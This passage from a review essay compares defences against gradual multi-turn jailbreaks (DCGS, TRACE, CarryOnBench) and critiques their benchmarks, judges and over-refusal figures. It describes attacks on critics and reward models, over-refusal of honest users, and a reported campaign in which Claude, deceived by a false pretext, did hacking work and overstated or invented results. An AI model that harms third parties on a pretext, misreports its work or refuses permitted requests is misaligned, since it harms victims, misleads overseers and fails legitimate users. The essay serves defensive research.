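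The simulator takes each conversation's label, benign or adversarial, from the dataset, and other models judge every reply the agent gives. The paper prints the partner's instructions for CARES-18k. All four versions tell the partner to approach the target question gradually over several turns and to steer the agent back if it wanders off. The rules are the same for auditing safety and auditing over-refusal. This design is sensible because an agent can't do well just by treating a slow approach as a sign of hostility. But it makes the benign partners unusual, since a nurse with an urgent question would probably ask it straight away. These tests don't show how the agent would respond to her.

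Belaire and colleagues report two measures. The defence success rate is the share of adversarial conversations in which the agent neither responds harmfully nor tries to help the adversary. The goal completion rate is the share of benign conversations in which it gives correct and safe information. Neither figure means much alone, because an agent that refused everything would score 100% on defence and 0% on completion.

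The researchers trained five models from different random seeds and used five test sets, each with 100 prompts held out from training. They don't make clear whether every model was tested on every set.

### Results with the main model

In the main experiment, Zephyr-7b-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, writes the guesses and replies, and the critics are also built on it. The table compares the two forms of DCGS with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no added defence, and with four existing defences. CAT is a version of Zephyr trained against adversarial attacks. DCR is a model fine-tuned on contrasting examples to reduce over-refusal. TPO repeatedly revises a reply using written feedback, and SmoothLLM alters the prompt to disrupt any adversarial string at its end. The first four columns of numbers give defence success and the last three give goal completion, all in percent.

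| Method | Defence: CARES-18k | Defence: WildJailbreak | Defence: RedBench | Defence: HarmBench | Completion: CARES-18k | Completion: WildJailbreak | Completion: RedBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDCGS | 62.5 | 69.0 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| VDCGS | 56.1 | 60.5 | 56.6 | 44.5 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 97.5 |
| CAT | 65.0 | 30.0 | 34.4 | 26.2 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 75.8 |
| TPO | 14.0 | 60.0 | 52.1 | 38.9 | 95.0 | 90.0 | 99.2 |
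| DCR | 17.3 | 23.2 | 56.7 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 93.1 | 99.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 2.0 | 56.0 | 15.0 | 13.7 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 45.0 | 8.8 | 5.0 | 90.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

RDCGS has the highest defence success on three of the four datasets, and no other method does well on all four. RDCGS still fails in about a third of adversarial conversations. On CARES-18k, CAT defends slightly better (65.0 against 62.5), but it completes only 80% of benign goals there and does much worse on the other datasets. VDCGS leads less clearly. DCR beats it on HarmBench and matches its defence on RedBench while completing slightly more benign goals, and TPO comes within half a point of its defence on WildJailbreak.

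The regret form, RDCGS, also leaves more benign users without help. On WildJailbreak, goal completion falls from 99% with VDCGS to 90% with RDCGS. If one partner in ten were an adversary, RDCGS would stop 8.5 more attacks per 1,000 conversations but fail 81 more benign users. It would then be the better choice only if a successful attack did at least 9.5 times as much harm as a failed benign request. That threshold is 3.5 on CARES-18k and 2.8 on RedBench. In the invented payoffs for the nurse's question, helping an adversary was twice as bad as refusing a benign partner. At that ratio, VDCGS would be better on all three datasets.

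Some of these differences could be due to chance, and the main results have no margins of error. A rate near 60% has a standard error of about 2 points if it comes from 500 conversations and about 5 points if it comes from 100. On CARES-18k and WildJailbreak, all sixteen figures for GPT-4o, CAT, TPO and SmoothLLM are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 500 conversations each. Either the researchers rounded the figures or they tested these baselines on fewer conversations. CAT's lead of 2.5 points is therefore weak evidence that it defends better, but GPT-4o's deficit of more than 57 points on the same dataset is far too large to be chance.

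DCGS also had an advantage in training. Its critics were trained on conversations in the simulator, and the paper describes no other simulator for the tests, so the partner's way of talking was probably familiar to them even though the prompts were new. CAT and DCR were trained on other material. Belaire and colleagues also don't say whether they used separate data to choose $\beta = 0.2$, the weight in the regret formula. If they used the test prompts, the RDCGS scores are somewhat too high.

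Another analysis tracks the share of adversarial conversations that remain free of harm after each turn. Both forms of DCGS stay ahead of the other methods at every turn and decline more slowly. This supports the claim that the critic helps in longer conversations, but it also shows that defence success depends on how long the partner may keep trying. The description of the simulator doesn't give a limit on the number of turns. If a success rate of 62.5% came from five-turn conversations with the same risk at each turn, the agent would have a 9% chance of failing at each turn, and only 39% of conversations would remain free of harm after ten turns.

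### Adding the critics to a stronger model

The best evidence for DCGS comes from a test in which GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote all the text, and critics built on Zephyr chose among its guesses and replies.

| System | CARES-18k (defence / completion) | WildJailbreak (defence / completion) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning | 45.9 / 99.0 | 48.3 / 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning | 50.0 / 99.4 | 50.8 / 97.9 |
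| GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, plus VDCGS | 58.1 / 96.0 | 61.3 / 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, plus RDCGS | 75.5 / 96.2 | 71.3 / 98.5 |

Unlike the main experiment, this one also tests the same model without a defence. RDCGS raises defence success on CARES-18k by 29.6 points and lowers goal completion by 2.8. On WildJailbreak it raises defence success by 23 points without lowering goal completion. The margins on the defence scores, labelled "variance" in the paper, run from 1.8 to 5.9, so the gains are much too large to be noise.

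Medium reasoning, in which the model works through the problem before it answers, gains only 2.5 to 4.1 points. Belaire and colleagues use it as a stand-in for thinking in two stages, but it is imperfect because DCGS also asks the model explicitly what the partner wants and produces five guesses and five replies each turn. A better control would use the same prompts and pick among the candidates at random. The tests lack this control, so some of VDCGS's gain may come from the prompts rather than the critics. But the scores must matter to some extent, since RDCGS and VDCGS differ only in how they score the guesses and RDCGS defends 17.4 points better on CARES-18k.

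According to the abstract, the method outperforms frontier models. The evidence is a comparison with GPT-4o, which was about two years old when the paper appeared, and with a small model from a newer series. The results don't show how much the critics would improve the strongest current models.

### How much depends on the base model

Belaire and colleagues repeated the main experiment with two other open models, Qwen3.5-9b and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The table shows how defence success changes from VDCGS to RDCGS.

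| Base model | CARES-18k | WildJailbreak | RedBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 56.1 → 62.5 | 60.5 → 69.0 | 56.6 → 64.6 | 44.5 → 68.1 |
| Qwen | 67.9 → 72.1 | 76.8 → 81.9 | 81.7 → 89.8 | 73.4 → 78.3 |
| Llama | 43.6 → 56.4 | 72.4 → 71.4 | 72.3 → 89.1 | 66.0 → 70.2 |

RDCGS defends better than VDCGS in 11 of the 12 comparisons and does one point worse in the other, Llama on WildJailbreak. But the base model often matters more than the objective. Replacing Zephyr with Qwen under VDCGS raises defence success by an average of 20.5 points, while changing the objective from value to regret raises it by 11.6 points with Zephyr, 8.2 with Llama and 5.6 with Qwen. On every dataset, Qwen with the simpler value objective defends better than Zephyr with the regret objective.

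Goal completion also varies with the model. On WildJailbreak, VDCGS completes 99.0% of benign goals with Zephyr, 89.8% with Qwen and 73.9% with Llama. An operator who chose DCGS for its high completion rate with Zephyr could see a much lower rate after switching to Llama.

The paper doesn't report how Zephyr, Qwen or Llama score without DCGS, which is the most important gap in the main results. Qwen's 72.1% on CARES-18k would be impressive if the model stopped 30% of attacks by itself, but much less so if it stopped 70%. CAT is the nearest substitute for a baseline because it started from Zephyr, but its extra training changed it. Anyone with the researchers' code could fill the gap by running the three models without DCGS through the same simulator.

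### Simulated partners and model judges

Every partner in these tests is a language model. Research on customer-service agents gives some idea of the error this can introduce. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative and more like one another, gave complete information earlier, and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. On a 100-point index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, and people compared with other people scored 92.7.

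The partners in the DCGS tests are instructed to reveal their goals slowly, but their cooperativeness could still inflate goal completion, for example if they accept a vague answer that would annoy a real patient. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that agent success on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. With Zephyr, the two forms of DCGS differ by less than that on three of the four datasets. Both forms faced the same simulator, so the choice of partner needn't explain the difference, but another partner might well change its size. Belaire and colleagues don't name the model that played the partner.

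Neither of those papers included tests with hostile users. A safety-trained language model may give a weak imitation of an attacker, which would make every defence look more effective than it is.

Automatic judges can be unreliable at deciding whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on replies that models had given under attack, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. One of the four was LlamaGuard-3, which is also a guard model in the DCGS experiments. The full set had 6,642 replies, all of which another automatic judge had already classed as harmful. People rated 1,437 of them harmful, going by the paper's counts (the percentages printed beside the counts are swapped). The audit therefore mainly shows false alarms and gives little information about harmful replies that judges miss. Some of its attacks also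 produce distorted text unlike anything in a conversation with a simulated patient.

False alarms matter in the DCGS tests because a single reply judged harmful ends the conversation. If a guard wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, an agent that never did harm would still fail in 23% of five-turn conversations. False alarms could also favour DCGS, which trains on the same rewards that the simulator uses to judge replies, so its critics can learn to avoid wording that sets off the guard. DCGS would then score higher than defences that never trained with the guard, even if it prevented no more harm than they did.

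Training RDCGS with three different guard models provides a partial check. Defence success was 65.3% on CARES-18k and 68.1% on WildJailbreak with ShieldGemma-2b, 62.5% and 69.0% with LlamaGuard-3, and 58.4% and 63.9% with LlamaGuard-2. So the method doesn't depend on one particular guard, although changing the guard moves the CARES-18k score about as much as changing the objective does. The check would be stronger if a single independent judge had scored all three versions. Belaire and colleagues don't say whether the test-time judge changed along with the training guard, and they report no human ratings.

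GPT-4o resisted 45% of attacks on WildJailbreak, where some requests are disguised, but only 5% on HarmBench, where all are openly harmful. Gradual disclosure would make the open requests harder to recognise, but it's difficult to see why they would become so much harder to recognise than the disguised ones. Human labels on a few hundred conversations would show whether the partner or the judge is responsible for the gap.

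### An adversary who targets the critic

The simulated partner reacts to what the agent writes, but its printed instructions don't mention a critic or suggest a new approach after a refusal, and it doesn't learn from failed conversations. The tests therefore don't cover an adaptive adversary who looks for the critic's errors and exploits them.

Experiments on web agents suggest that this is a serious omission. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) studied agents that carry out tasks on websites while an attacker tampers with a small part of what they see. In one design, a language model proposes several actions and a value function helps choose among them, much as the critics in DCGS choose among guesses and replies. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants.

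| Parts of the agent under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Language model, with no value function present | 31% |
| Language model, with the value function intact | 26% |
| Language model and value function | 38% |
| Value function only | 8% |

An intact value function blocked some attacks, but a compromised one left the agent less safe than it was with no value function. The differences of 5 and 7 points are modest for a benchmark of 200 tasks, but Wu and colleagues found the same pattern when they added an evaluator that reviews a finished attempt and can trigger a second one. Attack success fell from 31% to 25% with an intact evaluator and rose to 36% with a compromised one. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, still relies on this work for its warning that extra reasoning steps can make an agent more vulnerable to attack.

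In the experiment with an intact value function, the attacker had not altered that function's input. A dialogue critic never has that protection, because the partner writes half the conversation it scores. The critic is therefore closer to the case in which both components are attacked. It is still unknown how easily a partner could raise the critic's scores with ordinary sentences.

Later work on mathematics shows that learned scores can drift far from the truth. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to maximise scores from process reward models, which score each step of a solution and so do a similar job to a critic. The language models reached scores above 0.9 out of 1 while getting fewer than 4% of the answers right. DCGS applies much less pressure to the scores because it only chooses among a few texts that a frozen model has written, and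 comparable pressure would have to come from the partner.

The same researchers searched directly for text that would raise the scores of faulty solutions when added to them. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 with the smallest reward model they tested and from 0.29 to 0.35 with a larger one from the same family. With a model from another family, it fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the search failed on this model because it rates a solution by its worst step, so text that improves the score of one step can lower another's. DCGS would lack this protection because it averages a reply's token scores. The model from the other family, however, kept giving high scores to solutions paired with the wrong question.

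Accuracy in ordinary tests does not reliably predict such weaknesses. *EST-PRM* (2026) altered 4,687 chains of reasoning without changing their correctness and scored them with five reward models. Different models were vulnerable to different alterations, and a model that was more accurate on the original text could be less robust to changes. The paper cautions that these findings may not apply to dialogue.

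Training the critic against attacks may help. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains the scorer against a generator that turns correct steps into subtly wrong ones meant to be accepted. A dialogue version could reward simulated partners when they raise the critic's score for a wrong guess about their intent. The training would probably need several kinds of attack, because *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that the benefit depends on which attack the scorer trains on and which it later faces.

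Researchers can already test a defence against someone who knows how it works. For *Verifying Intent and Harm* (2026), researchers tested a defence that assesses the intent behind a request and the harm in the response. They gave a language model a general description of the defence and had it use that description to rewrite harmful prompts. Another model checked that the rewrites kept the same harmful aim, and it agreed with human labels in 91.7% of audited cases. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable test of DCGS or an independent replication of its results.

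## Telling a gradual attack from an innocent clarification

A gradual attack and an honest misunderstanding can look alike for several turns. In both, the partner asks for something the agent is reluctant to give, adds some context and asks again. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) points out that a detector has to read the dialogue history to tell them apart.

In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resist partners who work up to a harmful request gradually. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) examines the opposite mistake by testing whether models start helping honest users once they explain a first request that looked harmful.

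### Two readings before every answer

TRACE is a version of the small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that writes a hidden assessment before each reply:

1. It lists any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, choosing from 11 cues. These cover social pressure, gradual or indirect approaches to a target, reframing, and ways of getting round a refusal. A sensitive topic alone doesn't count as a cue.
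2. It writes the strongest case that the partner is benign and the strongest case that the partner is an adversary, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. The score determines the action. The model allows the request at 1 or 2, responds with caution at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.
5. It writes the reply, which is the only part the partner sees.

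Caution corresponds to the bounded help in the nurse's example. A conversation reaches 3 when the pattern of turns shows a harmful direction, and 4 when a natural, helpful answer to the latest message would itself be harmful. The model therefore still gives a limited answer to a harmless question from a partner who seems to be working toward something harmful.

Miah and colleagues ask for both readings because a model that settles on one early tends to produce reasons for it afterwards. The two ratings differ from a belief because they needn't add up to a fixed total. A belief could be 0.5 when there is strong evidence on both sides or when there is no evidence on either, but the ratings would both be high in the first case and low in the second.

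Among turns with an adversarial rating of 5 or 6, TRACE moves from declining to allowing as the benign rating rises from 2 to 8. Its ratings therefore correlate with its actions. But the researchers didn't test a version that writes out only one reading, so it's unclear whether writing out both improves the decision.

### Training data and the two stages

The researchers generated 4,000 adversarial conversations by running five automated attack methods against other language models. The attacks covered 300 harmful goals, 120 of which they reserved for the final tests. They added 2,400 ordinary conversations on non-sensitive topics and 600 harmless conversations on sensitive ones. To make each sensitive conversation, they took a harmless question that sounds alarming and had a language model write up to three exchanges leading up to it. TRACE's data therefore included honest partners who approached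 a delicate question gradually, as attackers do.

They cut each conversation into several examples, one ending at each user message, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each example with cues, ratings, a risk score and an action. When the action was to decline, they replaced the original reply with a safe refusal. Two graduate students independently labelled 200 examples. Their agreement on the choice of action was 0.92 with each other, and 0.82 and 0.81 with Claude, where 1 is perfect agreement. The labels are fairly consistent, but they record how a conversation looks at a given point, whereas the DCGS simulator recorded what the partner wanted.

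The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from 12,500 examples to reproduce the assessment and the reply. The second is reinforcement learning on 5,700 examples. The model writes eight outputs for each example, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = 0.3\,(R^{\text{score}}_i - \bar{R}^{\text{score}}) + 0.2\,(R^{\text{cue}}_i - \bar{R}^{\text{cue}}) + 0.5\,(R^{\text{beh}}_i - \bar{R}^{\text{beh}}),$$

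where the bars mark group averages. The three rewards cover the accuracy of the risk score, the accuracy of the cues and the behaviour of the reply. Every batch mixes attacks, ordinary conversations and sensitive but harmless ones.

### How the reward treats mistakes

| Model's risk score compared with the label | Reward |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1 |
| One point too high | −0.2 |
| One point too low | −0.4 |
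| Two or more points off, in either direction | −1 |

The heavier penalty for underestimating risk has only a small effect. Suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to the right score being 3 and $1-p$ to it being 2. Choosing 3 earns $p - 0.2(1-p)$ on average, and choosing 2 earns $(1-p) - 0.4p$. Choosing 3 is better once $p$ exceeds $1.2/2.6$, or about 0.46, compared with 0.5 if the penalties were equal.

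Larger errors all receive the same maximum penalty, so rating an openly harmful request as harmless is penalized as heavily as the reverse. The paper justifies the maximum penalty by noting that a two-point error always changes the action. But a one-point error can change it too. Rating a 4 as a 3 turns a refusal into a limited answer, yet it receives the same 0.4 penalty as rating a 5 as a 4, which doesn't change the action.

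The behaviour reward matters more because of its weight and how it treats refusals. Another language model, Qwen3-8B, judges whether the reply refuses, whether it has any substance and how harmful it is. If the right action is to allow the request, a refusal earns −1, the same as a harmful answer. A refusal also earns −1 if the right action is caution. The DCGS rewards, by contrast, still give one of the two available points for refusing a benign partner. TRACE also gives short replies less credit, because without this the model drifted towards brief answers with little substance.

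All these rewards concern the next reply. TRACE has no equivalent of the DCGS critic, which predicts rewards from later turns. Instead, TRACE relies on reading the history and on the middle risk score, which serves as a warning about where the conversation is going.

### Results under attack

Miah and colleagues tested TRACE on the 120 reserved goals against seven attack methods, two of which were absent from its training. Attackers could try several times, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The table compares TRACE with the original Llama model and with STAIR, the best of six rival defences on average. STAIR also reasons before it answers, but its safety training used single-turn data. The first two averages in the table come from separate results in the paper.

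| | No defence | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, five methods used in training | 79.0% | 35.2% | 12.5% |
| Attack success, two methods absent from training | 64.6% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| Attack success, all seven | 74.9% | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| Harmless prompts answered in full | 93.0% | 53.1% | 93.3% |

TRACE's lead over STAIR is about 23 points on the familiar attacks but only 2.5 on the new ones. One of the new methods escalates in small steps, and it succeeded on 20.0% of goals against TRACE and 24.2% against STAIR. The other works through analogies and succeeded on 19.2% and 20.0%, a difference of one goal in 120. The small-step method wasn't entirely new, since gradual escalation is on the list of cues and the paper cites the method when explaining that cue. The overall comparison of 14.5% with 31.4% therefore reflects TRACE's performance on attacks it had trained on more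 than its performance on attacks in general. Against the new attacks, TRACE protects about as well as STAIR while refusing far fewer harmless prompts.

In attack conversations, TRACE finds at least one cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It allows 97% of first requests and declines 76% of seventh ones. The second training stage accounts for much of the model's resistance, since 29.0% of attacks succeeded after the first stage alone.

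Applying the same training to Qwen3-8B cut average attack success from 77.0% to 13.8%. The paper reports no over-refusal results for that version, so some of the drop might come from refusing harmless requests more often. A separate attack method that makes repeated single-message attempts still succeeded against the Llama version of TRACE on 11.7% of goals within three attempts and 38.3% within ten.

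The attackers adjusted to the model's replies, but Miah and colleagues describe none that knew how TRACE works. They acknowledge that someone who knew its list of cues could phrase requests to avoid them or try to manipulate the hidden assessment. They tested only text conversations in English.

### The honest partner missing from the tests

In an ablation of TRACE, the researchers simplified the behaviour reward to a harm score with a basic check on refusals, and left the sensitive but harmless conversations out of the second stage. The success rates of two attack methods fell from 20.8% to 0.8% and from 21.7% to 3.3%. But the model refused far more harmless prompts in the larger of two over-refusal tests, 36.7% instead of 7.0%. The paper concludes that both the detailed reward and the extra data are essential. Because the researchers changed both at once, we can't tell from this result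 how much each contributes.

The over-refusal tests consist of 2,077 and 250 separate prompts. Neither test includes an honest partner who is refused, explains and tries again, and TRACE's instructions put such partners at a disadvantage. If the model has kept refusing and the partner keeps rewording the request, the model must treat that persistence as a strong sign of an adversary, even if the latest message is milder. It must also not lower the risk score merely because the partner gives an academic or journalistic purpose.

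The paper reports that TRACE finds almost no cues in benign multi-turn conversations, and takes this as evidence that the cues indicate manipulation rather than sensitive topics. But if those conversations resemble the ordinary ones in the training data, they contain no sensitive topics, so the result can't show which of the two the cues indicate.

### Honest users who explain themselves

All the users in CarryOnBench, the benchmark in *Useless but Safe?*, have innocent intentions. In the paper's opening example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, and the model refuses. The user then explains that they are taking a course in social media marketing.

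Zheng and colleagues collected 398 requests like this, each with a harmless purpose. The purposes come from an earlier dataset in which 21 people judged whether each request was safe in its context. After the first reply, the simulated user makes one of seven moves per turn:

- Clarifications explain the purpose, ask again with the purpose in view, or turn to a related question that serves it.
- Challenges complain about the reply or reword the original request without adding any context.
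- Empty moves only hold the conversation open, with a pause or a brief acknowledgement.

A program fixes the order of the moves and Gemini 3 Flash writes the words, so the effect of each move can be separated from the effect of its phrasing. Each of the 14 models takes part in 5,970 conversations, 15 for every request, and answers two to six times in each. The user clarifies at least once in ten of the 15 conversations.

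The utility measure is a checklist of about 18 pieces of information that would serve the harmless purpose. To build the checklists, the researchers told five capable models the purpose, split their harmless answers into single items and removed those that could assist misuse. The utility of a conversation is

$$U = \frac{\text{number of items covered in at least one reply}}{\text{number of items on the checklist}}.$$

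If the first reply covers five of 18 items and the second repeats three of those and adds four new ones, $U$ is 9/18, or 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether a reply covers an item. It agreed with two of the researchers on 72% and 79% of items, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 78%. GPT-5.2 separately rates the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and a conversation counts as harmful if any reply scores 4 or 5.

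### How much clarification helps

The table shows five of the 14 models and the average of all of them. The first four columns of numbers give utility, and the last two give the share of harmful conversations, all in percent.

| Model | First reply | One reply, purpose stated at the outset | Several turns, no clarification | Several turns, with clarification | Harmful at first reply | Harmful with clarification |
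|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5 | 25.2 | 15.3 | 52.5 | 5.6 | 28.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 45.9 | 28.5 | 49.9 | 7.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4 | 63.2 | 42.8 | 65.4 | 4.3 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 66.3 | 24.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6 | 70.7 | 49.6 | 75.2 | 9.4 | 65.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 24 | 53 | 35 | 60 | 13 | 42 |

Thirteen of the 14 models gave more information over several turns with clarification than in one reply to a user who stated their purpose at the start. The exception, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 1.3 points lower over several turns. Zheng and colleagues think this suggests that building up context over a conversation works better than stating the purpose directly.

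The comparison doesn't establish that, because it sets the combined content of two to six replies against a single reply. In conversations with clarification, the average later reply covers only 31 to 33% of the checklist, against 53% for the single reply to a user who stated the purpose at the start. Some of the later replies answer a pause or a complaint, which lowers their average. A fairer test would let the user who states the purpose at the start ask just as many follow-up questions.

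The sounder comparison is with conversations of the same length but no clarification. Against that baseline, clarification raises utility from 35% to 60%. Some of this gain probably comes from clearer instructions rather than greater trust. Even a model that trusted the user completely could miss what a marketing student needs when answering the first request, because the user hasn't mentioned the course yet.

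When users explained their purpose, the reply's utility rose 16.4 points above the same model's average. When they asked again with the purpose in view, utility rose 14.9 points, but the harm score rose more than twice as much as it did after an explanation (0.84 against 0.32). Challenges lowered utility by 7.1 points without making replies safer. Utility was lower still after pauses and acknowledgements, and the paper concludes that models treat a user who pauses to think as more suspicious than one who argues. A simpler explanation is that a user who says "I see, okay" isn't requesting anything, so a reply with little content is appropriate.

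### What the same words would get a liar

The share of harmful conversations rose in every model, from 4.3 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.6 for Qwen3-Next-80B. Conversations that began with an outright refusal ended up about as harmful as those that began with a helpful answer.

Some of the rise occurs because more replies give more chances for one of them to be harmful. The average harm score rose by about 0.65 points even when the user never clarified, compared with 1.46 when they did. The printed instructions for the harm judge include a user instruction and the model's reply, but not the conversation history or a separate statement of the harmless purpose, so the judge could count an answer that suits an honest student as harmful.

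The harm figures are a doubtful measure of what honest users receive, but a useful indication of what a liar could obtain. The model receives only text, so it would give an adversary who typed the simulated student's messages the same replies with the same probabilities. A determined adversary could presumably obtain more harmful material, since the simulated users weren't trying to extract any.

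### The value of an explanation that anyone can copy

Let $h$ be the probability that an honest partner gives a certain explanation after a refusal, and $m$ the probability that an adversary gives it. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds that the partner is honest} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{h}{m}.$$

How convincing the explanation sounds matters only insofar as it reflects how often honest partners and adversaries give it. Suppose the agent puts the probability of a benign partner at 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1. With the payoffs from the nurse's example, full help becomes the best response only above 6 to 1, so the explanation must be more than twice as common among honest partners as among adversaries. If 80% of honest partners give it, fewer than 40% of adversaries must give it for full help to be the best response.

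| Adversaries who give the explanation | New odds | New belief | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 to 1 | 0.96 | Full help |
| 40% | 6 to 1 | 0.86 | Full or bounded help (equal) |
| 60% | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | Bounded help |
| 80% | 3 to 1 | 0.75 | Bounded help |
| 100% | 2.4 to 1 | 0.71 | Bounded help |

At 80%, the agent's belief doesn't change, as with the claim to be a nurse, which anyone can make. At 100%, the explanation should make the agent slightly more suspicious, because some honest partners don't explain.

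The first row can't last if adversaries know how the agent responds and lose nothing by copying the explanation. If the agent gives full help only after an explanation, every adversary will explain, and the last row applies. Giving full help only after silence fails for the same reason. The agent also can't sensibly give full help in both cases, because its beliefs after an explanation and after silence must average out to the original 0.75, so at least one of them is below the threshold. An explanation that adversaries lose nothing by copying can still shift the belief a little, as in the third row, but it can't justify moving from bounded to full help.

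The argument assumes that partners choose their words after they know their own aim. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this assumption to distinguish cheap talk from Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits beforehand to a rule for what to say. Someone who starts a conversation with a dialogue agent has made no such commitment.

Training can easily teach a model the wrong ratio. If a model were trained only on users like those in CarryOnBench, its data would contain no false explanations, and it would learn to treat every explanation as proof of innocent intent. TRACE's adversarial conversations are full of pretexts, while the description of its sensitive but harmless ones mentions no user who explains after a refusal. A model trained on such data can learn to treat explanations as a sign of harmful intent, regardless of how often its actual users explain themselves honestly.

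The same formula applies to persistence. Suppose that after each refusal, every adversary continues and half of the honest partners give up. Each refusal then halves the odds that a remaining partner is honest, and the belief falls from 0.75 to 0.60 after one refusal and 0.43 after two. TRACE's rule about persistence would be right under those conditions, but wrong if honest partners were as persistent as adversaries. Neither study measured how often each kind of partner persists. TRACE's rates came indirectly from the attack programs and Claude's labels, and the users in CarryOnBench are scripted never to give up.

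### Using an explanation without believing it

A partner's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't change the agent's belief that the partner is benign, because it shows what an honest partner would need. In the nurse's example, bounded help was worth 7 with a benign partner and −2 with an adversary. Suppose the partner mentions a patient who may have taken too much, and the agent responds with the warning signs and where to get urgent help. Suppose this raises the payoff with a benign partner to 9 and leaves the payoff with an adversary at −2. At a belief of 0.75, bounded help is now worth $0.75 \times 9 - 0.25 \times 2 = 6.25$, up from 4.75, while full help is worth only 2.5. The belief needed for full help also rises, from 0.86 to 0.95, because full help now adds less for a benign partner.

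Claude Haiku 4.5's results in CarryOnBench fit this pattern. After clarification, its utility rose about 30 points over the first reply, while the share of harmful conversations rose only 4.3 points. Its replies still covered just half the checklist, so its caution made them less useful. GPT-5.4 covered about 65%, with a larger rise in harm.

To justify full help, the agent needs evidence that adversaries can't copy so easily. If 90% of honest nurses can present a valid credential and only 10% of adversaries can, seeing one raises the odds that the user is honest from 3:1 to 27:1, a probability of 0.96. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes credentials that a language model issues after reading authenticated data, such as financial or health records, without exposing the data. The paper lists manipulation of those records as a threat, and such manipulation would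 raise the 10%. A credential also shows someone's occupation, not their intent, so it doesn't protect against a nurse who means harm.

In a workplace, the agent can sometimes verify the user's explanation. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, includes adversarial users who respond to a refusal by claiming that management has already approved the request. Its honest users are instructed to cooperate if the agent needs approval and to suggest whom to ask. An adversary can imitate that cooperation, but an agent that contacts the manager through a channel the user doesn't control doesn't have to rely on the user's word.

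## Defences that do not depend on reading the user's intent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that hackers were using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state.

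The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude was wrong about whom it was working for, and it never saw the whole plan because the operators divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

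These findings come from Anthropic's own investigation. Its report doesn't name the victims or include technical evidence that would let outsiders check the attribution to China or the 80 to 90% figure. It also presents the campaign as the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. That fits poorly with its finding that the operators had to check Claude's claims carefully, because Claude often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work. Yet in one of the report's examples, the operators spend 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work.

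Anyone can claim to be a security firm, so the claim was little evidence of intent. The requests don't settle the matter either, because a firm testing a client's network and a spy breaking into it can ask for the same things. The difference is whether the network's owner has agreed, which nothing in the conversation can prove. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. The company then banned the accounts, notified the authorities and improved its cyber classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Other defences try to limit the damage even when the agent believes a false story.

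### Judging the reply instead of the person

One option is to judge a reply by how dangerous it would be whoever received it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI had trained earlier models either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The paper shows the weakness of the earlier approach with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more sinister.

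Such requests are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful applications. Safe-completion training begins with examples of three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests directly, gives general guidance without operational details when a topic is restricted, and otherwise declines with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then refines this behaviour with the reward

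$$r = h \cdot s.$$

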